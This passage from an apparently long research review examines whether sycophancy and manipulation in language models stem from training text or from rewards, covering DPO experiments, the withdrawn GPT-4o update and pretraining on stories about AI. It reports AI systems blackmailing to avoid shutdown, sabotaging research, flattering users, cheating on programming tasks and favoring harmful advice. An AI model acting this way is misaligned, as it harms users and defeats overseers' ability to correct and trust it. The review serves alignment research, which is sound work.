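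Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that people who rate responses to their own prompts favor agreement more than independent raters do, because a person who holds a mistaken belief is likely to prefer the response that confirms it. An experiment could test this by collecting both kinds of judgment for the same responses, building a reward model from each, and using each reward model to train a separate copy of the same starting model. The only planned difference between the copies would be who rated the responses.

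### The same pairs under different objectives

Researchers can also keep the preference data fixed and change how training uses it. Puri and Prakash (2026) did this with harmful advice in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* to study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of harmful behavior makes it behave badly in other areas too.

The training data consisted of 1,000 pairs of responses to medical questions and 1,000 to financial ones. Each pair contained sound advice and plausible but harmful advice of similar length, with the harmful advice labeled as better. The experiment used these pairs to train Llama and Qwen language models with SFT or DPO, and to further train two reward models built from the same language models. The test used 799 new pairs, written by a different model, from eight areas of advice. The figures are the percentage of test pairs in which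 the trained model favored the harmful response.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B, financial pairs | Llama 3.1 8B, medical pairs | Qwen3 8B, financial pairs | Qwen3 8B, medical pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (language model) | 24.8 | 24.8 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| SFT | 56.1 | 54.2 | 47.4 | 46.3 |
| DPO | 71.2 | 66.8 | 30.9 | 30.0 |
| Reward model | 95.5 | 87.6 | 95.7 | 91.5 |

SFT used only the harmful responses, while DPO also used the contrast with the sound ones. The contrast increased the preference for harm by 13 to 15 points in Llama but reduced it by about 16 in Qwen. Which objective does more harm can therefore depend on the starting model, even with the same text. Blank and colleagues had found that DPO made OLMo 3 more sycophantic than SFT on the preferred responses did, but the Qwen result is a reason not to generalize from that finding.

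The result can also depend on the test. The table compares the probabilities each language model assigns to two prepared responses. When the models wrote their own answers to open-ended questions, 1.2% to 8% of answers were misaligned after SFT, but none of 800 were misaligned after DPO. A model can thus learn to rank harmful advice above sound advice without giving harmful advice in a different setting.

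The reward models look the most vulnerable, but this comparison is less controlled. They had already been trained extensively as reward models, and the researchers measured their preferences by the scores they gave responses instead of by the probability of each response.

As a control, the study also trained a reward model on 1,000 medical pairs in which both responses were sound and the politer one was labeled as better. The Llama reward model then favored harmful advice in 9.5% of test pairs, compared with 0% before training and 87.6% after training on the harmful medical pairs. The training procedure alone therefore does not explain most of the effect. But the politeness pairs contained no harmful text, so this control changed the content as well as the preference. Shuffling the labels on the original pairs would have kept the text the same and made the reward meaningless.

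### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI changed the reward for GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model with a very large number of real users. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, and the company soon withdrew it. The blogger lennxa, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, quotes OpenAI's description of the behavior, which included validating doubts, fueling anger and urging impulsive actions as well as flattery. Some of this comes close to what Williams and colleagues had produced with simulated users.

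In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its follow-up, *Expanding on sycophancy*, described an update that combined a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have contributed to sycophancy.

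This makes the update a weak natural experiment. Fresher data may have changed the examples available for the model to imitate. Memory may have given it more information about individual users, which a model needs to adapt its flattery to them. OpenAI withdrew the changes together, so the withdrawal doesn't show which of them mattered.

The reward itself changed in two ways. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". Sycophancy could therefore have increased because the new thumbs-up signal rewarded it, because the primary signal suppressed it less, or both. Suppose a model would flatter in 20% of responses without the primary signal, and the signal divides the odds of flattery by 9, which lowers the rate to 2.7%. If the signal's weight is halved, it divides the odds by only 3,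 and the rate rises to 7.7%. Flattery nearly triples in this example even if the new signal neither rewards nor penalizes it. OpenAI's explanation also implies that the model already tended toward sycophancy, and that tendency may have come from its training data.

OpenAI's usual checks may have been unable to catch the problem. Before a launch, the company compares versions of a model on a small number of users, partly by counting their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model trained to earn such ratings could look better because it had become more flattering. To find the cause, OpenAI would have to retrain the update several times from the same starting model, leaving out one change each time, and test the new thumbs signal separately from the reduced weight of the old signal.

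## What happens when the corpus changes and the reward stays the same?

To reverse the previous design, researchers train several models on different corpora, put them all through the same fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and compare how they behave. Since the reward is identical, it can't by itself explain why one model behaves worse than another. The difference must start with the text, or with chance if the researchers trained each version only once.

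Studies of this kind often report that later training shrinks the differences between models. Part of the shrinkage can come from measuring in percentage points. For example, if a reward divides the odds of manipulation by 9, rates of 2% and 20% fall to 0.2% and 2.7%. The gap shrinks from 18 points to 2.5 but stays the same in log-odds. Only a change in the log-odds gap is a sign that text and later training interact. Differences can also grow, because in reinforcement learning each model learns from its own responses.

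### Controlled mixtures of mathematics

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) controlled the whole corpus by pretraining their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters. Nearly all their corpora contained the same mathematical documents. They added varying amounts of three collections of solved problems, each with a recognizable format: short programs in TinyGSM, another style of code in OpenMathInstruct1, and ordinary prose in OpenMathInstruct2. They then applied reinforcement learning on grade-school word problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.

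The reward did not depend on format, but one format almost always replaced the others. By the end of its first pass through the problems, a small model trained on all three collections wrote almost only TinyGSM-style programs, and most of its accuracy gain came at the same time. With a stronger KL penalty, which keeps the model closer to its starting point, it still wrote some solutions in prose.

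The odds formula explains most of this. If solutions in one format are more often correct, they earn more reward on average, and training raises their odds. One model initially wrote 62% of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in the TinyGSM style, but converged on TinyGSM, the more accurate format in most of the small models. So reward doesn't necessarily amplify the most common behavior in the corpus.

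Another result doesn't fit the formula. Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in the corpus and pretrained a new model, which began with a mix of formats similar to the first model's. Its TinyGSM solutions were again the most accurate, but reinforcement learning moved it to the OpenMathInstruct1 style, and it ended up less accurate than the first model. Unless this was chance variation between training runs, differences in their pretraining data led two models with similar base rates and the same reward to settle on different formats. The base rate would then not capture everything the data contributes, as in the string puzzles of Abdulsalam and colleagues.

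Model size also affected the type of solution. The 1-billion-parameter models tended to converge on prose, even when a small model trained on the same corpus had converged on programs.

### Setting the base rate directly

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) varied how often models wrote a particular film quotation about a box of chocolates, which models rarely produce. They made the quotation common by fine-tuning a model on a mixture in which a fifth of the examples contained it, and rare by reversing the objective, which lowered its probability to almost zero. They then gave all versions the same reward for output that contained the exact quotation.

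The models with the raised rate learned quickly, while those with the lowered rate never learned. Among unmodified models, Qwen2-7B began at about 3.5%, made no progress for 40 training steps, and then succeeded. Qwen3-1.7B began at about 0.5% and failed. These two models also differ in size and pretraining, so the comparison between the modified models is cleaner. A similar bottleneck appeared when the task was a single competition math problem.

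The failure depended on an all-or-nothing reward. Clay and colleagues also tried a reward that gave partial credit for text resembling the quotation, and they report that detailed enough feedback can teach a model behavior it would almost never have produced otherwise. Because near misses receive some reward, each round of training can build on the last.

The two studies concern mathematics and a planted sentence, and neither measured manipulation. The results of Zhao and colleagues would carry over only if a model treated manipulation somewhat as their models treated a solution format, as a distinct way of responding that reward can strengthen as a whole. This may be true of crude flattery, but it is less obvious for subtler manipulation, which in human writing blends into ordinary persuasion. Manipulative responses would also have to receive more reward than honest ones on average.

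The quotation experiment's result applies to manipulation only if the reward gives no partial credit. Approval rewards usually give partial credit, as with the graded ratings from Williams and colleagues' simulated users. A low base rate of manipulation probably protects a model less well under a graded reward than under an all-or-nothing one.

### Adding and removing text about AI

Tice and colleagues used the design to study harmful choices rather than solution formats. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. They trained the first on ordinary web text. For the second, they filtered out documents that mentioned AI or portrayed non-human minds as evil, about 9.3% of the pretraining data, and repeated other documents to replace them. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which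 an AI faced a high-stakes decision. The AI took the acceptable action in one model's documents and the misaligned action in the other's.

The test had 4,174 questions on topics including deception, sycophancy and the pursuit of power, and each question offered two possible actions. The researchers wrote synthetic documents to match 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents. The table gives the rate of misaligned choices before any post-training.

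| Text about AI | Questions with matching documents | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Documents about misaligned AI raised the rate by 6 points on the matching questions and did not raise it on the others. This is a smaller effect than we would expect if models simply imitated what they read about AI. Perhaps ordinary web text already contains so many such accounts that more of them teach little. Good examples had a much larger effect, and they lowered the rate even on questions for which the researchers had written no documents.

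All four models then went through the same SFT, with 2.15 million conversations, and the same DPO, with 270,000 pairs of responses. When Tice and colleagues prompted the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the model with good examples 9%. The gap had thus shrunk from 36 points to 25. In terms of odds, it shrank from a factor of about 8 to a factor of about 5, so some of the effect really did wear off. (The added prompt and the averaging over many questions make this a rough comparison.)

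After post-training, the model trained on text about misaligned AI was less misaligned than the model trained on ordinary text, although it had started out slightly more misaligned. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for later training to target. If so, a base model's behavior is a poor guide to how its corpus will affect the finished assistant, and removing harmful examples could make the assistant more misaligned.

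The model trained on the good examples also had less misalignment for post-training to correct. In several versions of the experiment, it became slightly more misaligned during post-training. Tice and colleagues attribute this increase to the safety data, which mostly covered toxic content and dangerous requests rather than deception or the pursuit of power.

### Content, amount or order?

The two models trained on additional documents saw more text about AI than the model trained on ordinary text, and the content of that text also differed. The amount alone can't explain why one chose misaligned actions 51% of the time and the other 9%, because both were trained on similar amounts of synthetic text about similar situations. But it could explain part of the difference between either of them and the model trained on ordinary text. Training another model on the same number of synthetic documents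 about a neutral subject would test this.

Other mixtures also suggest that the amount of data isn't the main factor. One contained 881 million tokens of classic fiction rewritten to include a kindly AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion. Another contained stories about a virtuous character whose name was a newly invented token. Both did much worse than the synthetic documents about high-stakes decisions. Tice and colleagues think those documents may have worked so well mainly because they resembled the test. They also point out that much of the text in stories is plot and scenery. Under either explanation, the headline fall from 45% to 9% is weak evidence of what training on general texts about good character would achieve.

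The same kind of text can also raise or lower misalignment in the final model depending partly on when it appears in training. One version inserted about 500 million tokens of good examples only in the last 1% of base-model training. After post-training, this model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model trained on about ten times as many of these documents spread throughout. Documents about misaligned AI had more lasting effects in some versions that inserted them late, whereas spreading them throughout training led to a better-behaved assistant.

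The researchers added the documents before post-training in all these versions, so they couldn't tell whether text has a special influence at that stage or would work as well if added later. They also trained each version only once, which took about 20,000 hours on a high-end processor.

The study's closest measure of manipulation was a personality questionnaire with questions on Machiavellianism, a tendency to exploit other people. The model trained on good examples scored lower on Machiavellianism than the models trained on ordinary text or documents about misaligned AI. But another model, trained on filtered text and documents about *misaligned* AI, had the lowest scores on negative traits, which weakens the apparent support for the content hypothesis. The questionnaire also doesn't measure how a model treats the people it talks to.

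### The same documents in a larger model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested some of Tice and colleagues' documents on a base model about the size of the one behind o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, another on the same number about misaligned AI, and a third on neither set. They then gave all three the same reasoning training, first SFT and then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. They left out safety training so that it couldn't obscure the effect of the documents.

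On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, though with smaller differences. The order mostly disappeared in tests less similar to the documents. One of these tests used real ChatGPT conversations selected because they tended to elicit deception, so it is more relevant to manipulation than two-option questions about fictional AI. The model trained on documents about good AI and the one trained on documents about bad AI did similarly well on it. In tests where the model acted as an agent, including ones that gave it opportunities to cheat on programming tasks, the three models' average scores were statistically indistinguishable.

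Where the documents improved the model's behavior in conversation, this was true both of those about well-behaved AIs and of those about badly behaved ones. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made AI safety more prominent to the model, regardless of how the AI in them behaved. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models copy the AI characters they read about, since reading about bad characters should then have made the model behave worse.

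The two experiments don't directly contradict each other, because their differences include model size, the amount of text and the later training. OpenAI also used only one kind of document and trained on it without mixing in ordinary text. But its results make it risky to use multiple-choice tests on a small base model to predict how a deployed assistant will behave.

### When later training conflicts with the text

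The effect of a corpus may survive later training only as long as that training doesn't settle the choice the corpus influences. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested this by varying both the text and the later training. They invented a task, choosing a crew for a trading voyage, that a model could not have learned about from the web. Some models were trained on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who maximize profit by taking the cheapest crew. Others were trained on text about dispatchers who follow a charter with seven rules. Fine-tuning then used 8,192 examples in which the cheapest crew was also the one the charter required.

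These examples fit both motives, so the documents determined which one each model learned. When the motives conflicted in testing, the charter model followed the charter 90% of the time, and the profit model chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. Given identical later training, this is close to the largest effect the documents could have had.

Replacing 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favored profit over the charter reversed the effect, and the charter model then followed the charter only 13% of the time. The replacements contained fewer than 100,000 tokens but outweighed 190 million tokens of documents. In ordinary conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about as much as before, so asking it about its principles would not have revealed the change.

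The effect of the charter documents also depended on the type of later training. In a model from Google's Gemma family, the documents raised charter-following by 34 points over a control model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the ambiguous examples. After reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous task, without written reasoning, they raised it by only 8 points. Both motives earned the same reward, but the models came to prefer the cheapest crew, possibly because comparing prices is easier than applying seven rules. A reward can weaken the influence of text even when it doesn't favor the opposite behavior.

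Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, went further and rewarded models for breaking rules they had learned. They trained copies of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to follow a constitution, a document that sets out a model's intended character. Its rules included avoiding harm, being honest and never gaming an evaluation. They then rewarded both the original model and the copies for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematical problems.

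In the original model, the share of harmful answers to such requests rose from 8% to 82% within 60 training steps. In the copies it reached 60% by then, so their odds of a harmful answer were about a third as high. After 120 steps, the shares were about equal. The reward slowly erased the copies' advantage, which would have persisted on the log-odds scale if the reward had multiplied the odds equally in all models.

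Even the delay wasn't due to the rule against harm, since a copy trained on a constitution without that rule learned about as slowly. Without this control, readers could easily conclude that the model was resisting a reward that conflicted with its principles.

The earlier training had a clearer effect on how the models misbehaved. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the copies reasoned that their rules did not apply, for example because a homemade blade was only a small weapon, compared with 34% for the original model. The copies' misbehavior also spread less to situations that the reward did not cover. On a test of honesty, the original model lied more often after the reward training, while the copies barely changed. After a different reward encouraged cheating on programming tasks, the copies learned to cheat on similar tasks too, but on simple writing tasks they cheated about half as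 often as the original.

So the same reward can produce similar rates of the rewarded behavior in models with different earlier training, yet affect the rest of their behavior differently. Khursheed and colleagues don't show that documents caused these differences, because the character training also included SFT and reinforcement learning. They also studied only one model and used a deliberately extreme reward. Real feedback favors manipulation less consistently, so earlier training may matter more.

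The effect of training on documents can last when later training encourages the same behavior. Anthropic trained models on 41 million tokens of documents about their intended behavior, then varied the amount of fine-tuning toward that behavior from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. At every number of examples, these models misbehaved less than models given only the fine-tuning.

### Did stories about evil AI teach Claude to blackmail?

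In a fictional test, Claude reads a company's emails and learns that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in such tests up to 96% of the time. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic attributed the behavior to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. The company added that its post-training "wasn't making it worse" but wasn't making it better either.

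The evidence comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, published as a short post and a longer version (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The researchers considered three explanations for Claude's manipulative behavior. Training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless might have accidentally rewarded it, training for other abilities might have produced it as a side effect, or safety training might have left a gap, so that Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They concluded that the third was largely responsible, since most of the safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations, while the test put Claude in the role of an agent with tools.

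When Kutasov and colleagues ran a smaller version of the safety-related post-training on a smaller model, misalignment fell only slightly and then leveled off. In a related test, where Claude could sabotage cancer research, it misbehaved more often if the scenario gave the AI a different name. They interpret this as the model dropping the character it had learned in safety training and reverting to its expectations about AI in general. They also trained base models on fictional stories about AI with good values, none of them specifically about blackmail, and misalignment fell. A larger mixture of stories and documents about Claude's constitution reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. Models trained on such documents kept their advantage through later reinforcement learning.

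The first result is good evidence that the safety training didn't create the behavior, but weaker evidence about the rest of post-training, which the smaller version mostly left out. Rewards for completing difficult tasks might still teach a model to pursue its goal by whatever means are available. Kutasov and colleagues reject this partly because alignment improved during their later reinforcement learning, but they had chosen the training tasks most likely to improve it. Ruling out this explanation would require measuring blackmail before and after the coding and agent training that Claude 4 received.

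The test with different names doesn't quite fit the claim that post-training made no difference. If the model behaves better when it is called Claude, safety training presumably helped somewhat. The test also can't identify which part of the pretraining text caused the remaining behavior. Thrillers about people often feature a cornered character with a compromising secret, so a model that had never read about evil AI might continue the scene in the same way.

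### From remedy to origin

The stories are the most memorable part of Anthropic's evidence, but they provide the least evidence about where the blackmail came from. Training on new text can reduce a behavior that earlier text did not cause. The stories reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, dividing its odds by about 8. If a badly designed reward had raised the rate to 65%, stories with the same effect on the odds would still have lowered it to 19%.

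Adding descriptions of tools to the safety training also reduced misalignment, even though the tools were of no use in the task. So did adding conversations in which Claude advises a person with a moral dilemma. These results are easier to explain if the behavior is sensitive to many kinds of training, whatever first produced it, than if each successful remedy reveals a different origin.

OpenAI's experiment provides a more direct reason for doubt, because it included a version of the blackmail test. The copy trained on text about well-behaved AI did better than the copy trained on text about misaligned AI, as Anthropic's account would predict. But both did substantially better than the copy trained on neither, so adding text about misbehaving AI reduced blackmail. An account based on simple imitation is therefore incomplete. Such text could still have been harmful in Claude's pretraining,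 where it wasn't labeled as a safety example and came in different amounts.

To find where the behavior comes from, researchers would have to remove the suspected cause instead of adding a remedy. Tice and colleagues did this by filtering text about AI out of the training data, and misaligned choices fell by about a third. This is better evidence for Anthropic's explanation than the two posts about Claude provide, but it supports only part of that explanation. Most of the misaligned choices remained, and the filter removed nearly all discussion of AI, including favorable accounts. The test also used two-option questions, because the models were too small to act as agents in a realistic blackmail scenario. Testing a larger model with the same training as Claude, except for the text about evil AI, would give a much clearer answer.

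Claude's blackmail plausibly came more from pretraining than from rewards in its safety training. The more specific claim, that stories about evil AI were the source, is still a reasonable guess, and Anthropic worded it as a belief. The result also covers only blackmail, in a situation that safety training had neglected. The same explanation may not apply to flattery, which occurs in ordinary conversation, where users' approval shapes the reward.

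### Text about persuasion, counseling and ethics

A developer worried about manipulation would most like to know how a model's behavior changes when its corpus contains more psychology, negotiation, counseling or moral philosophy. None of the experiments above varied this kind of text and then measured how the model tried to influence people. The closest material is Kutasov and colleagues' set of conversations about moral dilemmas, in which a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. Claude helps the user think it through, somewhat as a counselor would.

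Training on only 3 million tokens of these conversations reduced average misalignment from 22% to about 1% across tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. When the researchers skipped the last step of preparing the data, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the same training left misalignment at 19%. The prompts covered the same dilemmas in both cases, so the subject of the text mattered far less than how the adviser handled it. The same may be true of text on persuasion. A manual for con artists and a guide to recognizing them cover much the same techniques but could have opposite effects.

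Kutasov and colleagues also wrote about 12,000 stories in which an AI shows psychological skills, such as setting boundaries and staying calm in difficult conversations. Adding these to their other documents reduced misalignment by a factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the test. This is some reassurance that text about psychology isn't harmful in itself. The researchers are unsure whether the psychology mattered or whether any stories about a kind AI would have worked as well. They could test this by comparing these stories with others whose characters are equally kind but don't show these skills.

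Whether a text describes a behavior or demonstrates it may matter too. Baines and colleagues examined two charter rules that were absent from fine-tuning. Training on the charter documents raised compliance with these rules from 19% to 53% in their largest model. The increase was smaller when they replaced demonstrations of the two rules with descriptions of the same length. By analogy, an academic account of emotional blackmail might teach a model less of the behavior than a novel whose characters practice it. This is speculative, since following a shipping rule is very different from manipulating a person.

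An experiment that adds psychology text to the corpus would need to distinguish ability from inclination. A model trained on a lot of this text may be better at manipulating people when asked, without doing so more often on its own. To separate the two, researchers need to test each model with and without an instruction to manipulate. If the added text increased manipulation only when the model was instructed to manipulate, the corpus would have supplied the skill, and a later reward could still determine whether the model uses it.

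## Is the reward itself partly made of training data?

An experiment that changes the reward and keeps the text fixed, or the reverse, assumes that the two are separate inputs. In practice, each partly depends on the other. Developers build reward models from pretrained language models, and they take much of their fine-tuning text from models already trained with a reward. The model in training often writes the responses that raters compare, and during reinforcement learning it writes its own training text. Any of these links can make an effect of data look like an effect of reward, or vice versa.

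### Reward models inherit values from their base models

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined how much a reward model's scores still reflect the language model it was built from. They tested ten leading open reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then compared the ranks of words about agency (the pursuit of individual goals, as in "success" and "skills") and communion (relationships with others, as in "love" and "friends").

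The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the questions asked about the worst thing ever. The difference was moderate. Among the ten highest-scoring answers, the Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. Smaller Gemma and Llama language models, including versions with only pretraining, showed the same split in the probabilities they gave these words.

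The developers of the ten reward models may have used different preference data, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using the same preference pairs and training settings for both. With about 77,000 pairs from one collection, the gap between the two reward models narrowed for about the first third of training, then levelled off. With 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another collection, the number of pairs mattered but their source made little difference. It took roughly 100,000 pairs to largely remove the gap between Llama and Gemma, and that still did not close the gap between either one and a reward model built on Qwen. Two reward models from other researchers still differed strongly after more than 630,000 pairs, although their training method was designed to preserve some of the original language model's abilities.

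This is good evidence that preference data doesn't fully determine a reward model's judgments. It is weaker evidence about pretraining text, because Llama and Gemma differ in more than their corpora and the controlled runs started from instruct versions, which were already post-trained. The test also used single words and did not measure whether the reward models favored flattery or deception.

Changing the corpus in a manipulation study can also change the reward, even if the preference pairs stay the same. Suppose a developer pretrains two models, which manipulate in 2% and 20% of responses, and builds a reward model from each. The first reward model multiplies the odds of manipulation by 6 and the second by 12, solely because of what they inherited from the pretrained models. The rates rise to 10.9% and 75%, and the gap in log-odds grows from 2.51 to 3.20. A researcher who assumed the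 reward was constant would mistake the extra 0.69 for an interaction between data and reward, when it is a second effect of the data. Using one reward model for both avoids this problem, but that reward model still inherits biases from the model it was built from.

### An earlier reward can arrive as text

Text written by a preference-tuned model can carry the effects of that model's reward. Suppose one company's preference tuning raises its model's rate of flattery from 10% to 40%. A second company trains a base model on that model's answers until the new model flatters at the same rate. The second company has used no reward, so someone comparing its checkpoints would attribute the flattery to SFT. But if the first company had not rewarded flattery, the second company's model would flatter in only 10% of its responses.

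This weakens the conclusion that Yang and colleagues drew from finding most sycophancy already present after SFT. Their result still gives developers a reason to look at the SFT data, but it can't show that human approval played a small part in creating the behavior. Several SFT datasets for SmolLM3, one of their three models, have Qwen3 32B in their names, presumably because that model wrote the responses. Blank and colleagues found Qwen3 32B to be 22.5 times as sycophantic as Qwen3 0.6B, the smallest model in its family. In their SFT run, about half of the preferred responses came from Qwen3 32B and sycophancy rose modestly, which suggests that imitation can pass the trait on. Neither study shows that Qwen3 32B acquired its sycophancy from a reward.

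Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this influence, because the training details of the models that wrote the text are secret. As a preliminary check, they looked at human preferences that no model had influenced, using 1,000 pairs of replies from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. People on Reddit wrote both replies in a pair in answer to the same post, and one reply's vote score was at least twice the other's. Yang and colleagues scored each reply by how strongly it activated a pattern inside the model that they had linked to sycophantic answers.

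If readers rewarded sycophancy, the preferred replies should have scored clearly higher. They scored higher in only 52.0% to 52.6% of pairs, depending on the model, where 50% would mean no preference. In the preference data used to train the three models, the average difference between preferred and rejected responses was two to four times as large as in these pairs. Both kinds of reply scored lower than the developers' SFT and preference data, but Yang and colleagues caution that only the comparison within pairs is reliable, because human writing differs from model writing in style.

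The check provides limited reassurance. Reddit readers vote on advice to someone else, and people may be more generous to flattery when it is aimed at them. The pattern inside the model came from multiple-choice questions about opinions, so it may miss flattery in ordinary advice. The more fundamental problem is that the check concerns what Reddit readers like and leaves open how preference tuning changed the models that wrote the SFT data. A more direct test would generate SFT responses to the same prompts from an open model's checkpoints before and after preference tuning, then train a new model on each set.

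### A different reward produces different training text

When two copies of a model learn from different rewards, they also train on different text, because reinforcement learning uses on-policy data, meaning responses the model has just written. By the end, one copy may have trained on thousands of flattering responses and the other on almost none.

This difference in text is a confound when a researcher wants to know whether the scores matter apart from the text. Both copies then have to train on the same responses. One way to do this is to save every response from one training run, score the saved responses with each reward, and train a fresh copy on the responses with each set of scores. A developer who wants to know what will happen under a new reward should instead let the copies' responses diverge, because the change in text is part of how the reward works.

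In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) show what is lost with such a control, although they studied response quality and kept the preferences fixed. They trained small models with a relative of DPO that learns from pairs of responses. In online training, the model wrote new pairs as it trained, and a preference model labeled them. In offline training, the pairs came from a fixed dataset. Online training generally produced better responses for the same distance from the starting model.

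They then saved all the pairs from the online run, with their labels, and trained a fresh copy on them. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run almost exactly, as expected, because the same starting point and sequence of examples lead to the same updates. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, but training in random order did little better than training on the ordinary fixed dataset on three of the four tasks, and came close to online training on the fourth. The advantage of online training therefore depended on each response arriving while the model was still likely to write it.

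A shared log keeps the text constant but removes the feedback loop between a model and its own responses. Losing that loop could matter a great deal for manipulation, because the model in Williams and colleagues' simulated therapy chats seems to have reached harmful encouragement gradually. A log from a harmless model would contain few of the later steps, so a reward for approval might look safe. A log from a manipulative model would contain them all, but it would also give the second copy examples that it might never have written. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) found that reusing saved responses reduces exploration, and that fresh sampling helps most when the best-rewarded responses are far from what the starting model usually writes. The shared-log control is therefore least informative for behavior that the starting model rarely shows.

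Running both versions would help separate the effect of the scores from that of the feedback loop. If a reward for approval raises manipulation by 30 percentage points when each copy writes its own responses and by 10 when the copies share a log, the scores alone have some effect, but most of the increase depends on the feedback loop.

### The starting model writes the answers that raters compare

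Raters can only choose between the responses they see, and these often come from the model that developers are about to tune. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) shows how this can produce a reward that gives higher scores to responses with one of the model's quirks. Despite the name, the mechanism doesn't require the model to plan anything or to know that it is in training.

The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to link a quirk, mentioning "AI", with answer quality. When a prompt contained "can you", about half of the model's answers were good and mentioned "AI", and the rest were poor and did not. The researchers sampled four responses to each of 5,120 prompts, had GPT-4.1 rank them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and kept the best and worst as a preference pair. Only the preferred response mentioned AI in 41.2% of the pairs, and only the rejected response did in 0.1%.

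When two responses were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word "AI" 79.4% of the time. But its preference labels recorded only which response won, so a reward model trained on these pairs learned to reward the word as well as quality. The reward model scored the response with "AI" higher in 76.9% of similar pairs. Tuning the original model with either PPO or DPO then raised the share of responses mentioning AI from 19% to nearly 100%. Human raters produced a similar imbalance in the preference pairs, so the result doesn't depend on GPT-4.1.

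The same procedure with best-of-N amplified nine other biases, including claims that one gender is superior, promotion of Tesla and a drive for self-preservation. Some of these are closer to manipulation than a harmless keyword is.

Two further experiments separate the starting model's influence from that of the preference pairs. In the first, the researchers used independent reward models that scored responses containing the word "AI" slightly lower than otherwise similar ones. Best-of-N still increased the bias, because the original model's better answers were the ones that contained the word. In the second, they used reward models trained on the biased pairs to tune two different models in which the word was not linked with quality. The rate rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one model and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. The pairs can transfer a bias to another model, but the effect was much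 weaker than when the model being tuned already linked the word with quality.

Best-of-N did not increase the bias when responses with and without the word were about equally good, but when the biased responses were only slightly better, their rate tripled, from 11.0% to 33.2%. The same could happen with manipulation if a model's most helpful answers were also its most flattering. Raters who cared only about helpfulness would then teach the reward model to favor flattery, and human approval would appear to have caused a problem that began in the SFT data. However, the researchers deliberately created the link between the word and quality, and they leave open whether such links arise in normal training.

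### Is DPO data or reward?

DPO is the hardest method to classify. It trains on a fixed set of prompts, each with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, by minimizing

$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right),$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. The loss falls as the model raises the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Nothing in the formula is a separate reward, and the model writes nothing during training. In this respect DPO resembles SFT, and *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) accordingly groups it with offline methods, apart from reinforcement learning that samples new responses.

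But the labels matter as much as the texts, since reversing them nearly eliminated sycophancy in Blank and colleagues' experiment. This looks like a pure effect of reward. Yet the original labels did not record anyone's approval, since the preferred response was simply the one from the larger model. Blank and colleagues point out that the reward that best explains such labels is

$$r(x,y) = \ln\frac{p_C(y \mid x)}{p_R(y \mid x)},$$

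where $p_C$ and $p_R$ are the probabilities that the authors of the preferred and rejected responses give to a text. Here the reward is nothing more than a difference between two sources of text.

Changing those sources therefore changes the reward. Blank and colleagues trained 15 models with DPO on responses from different pairs of models, always treating the responses from one model in each pair as preferred. The log ratio of the two source models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' sycophancy, even though the preferred responses in the original data agreed with users no more often than the rejected ones. Larger models in the study were often more sycophantic, so part of the correlation may reflect differences in ability. In any case, there is no good answer to whether these 15 models differ because of data or reward.

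The difficulty isn't limited to DPO. Solving the formula for the best distribution under a reward gives

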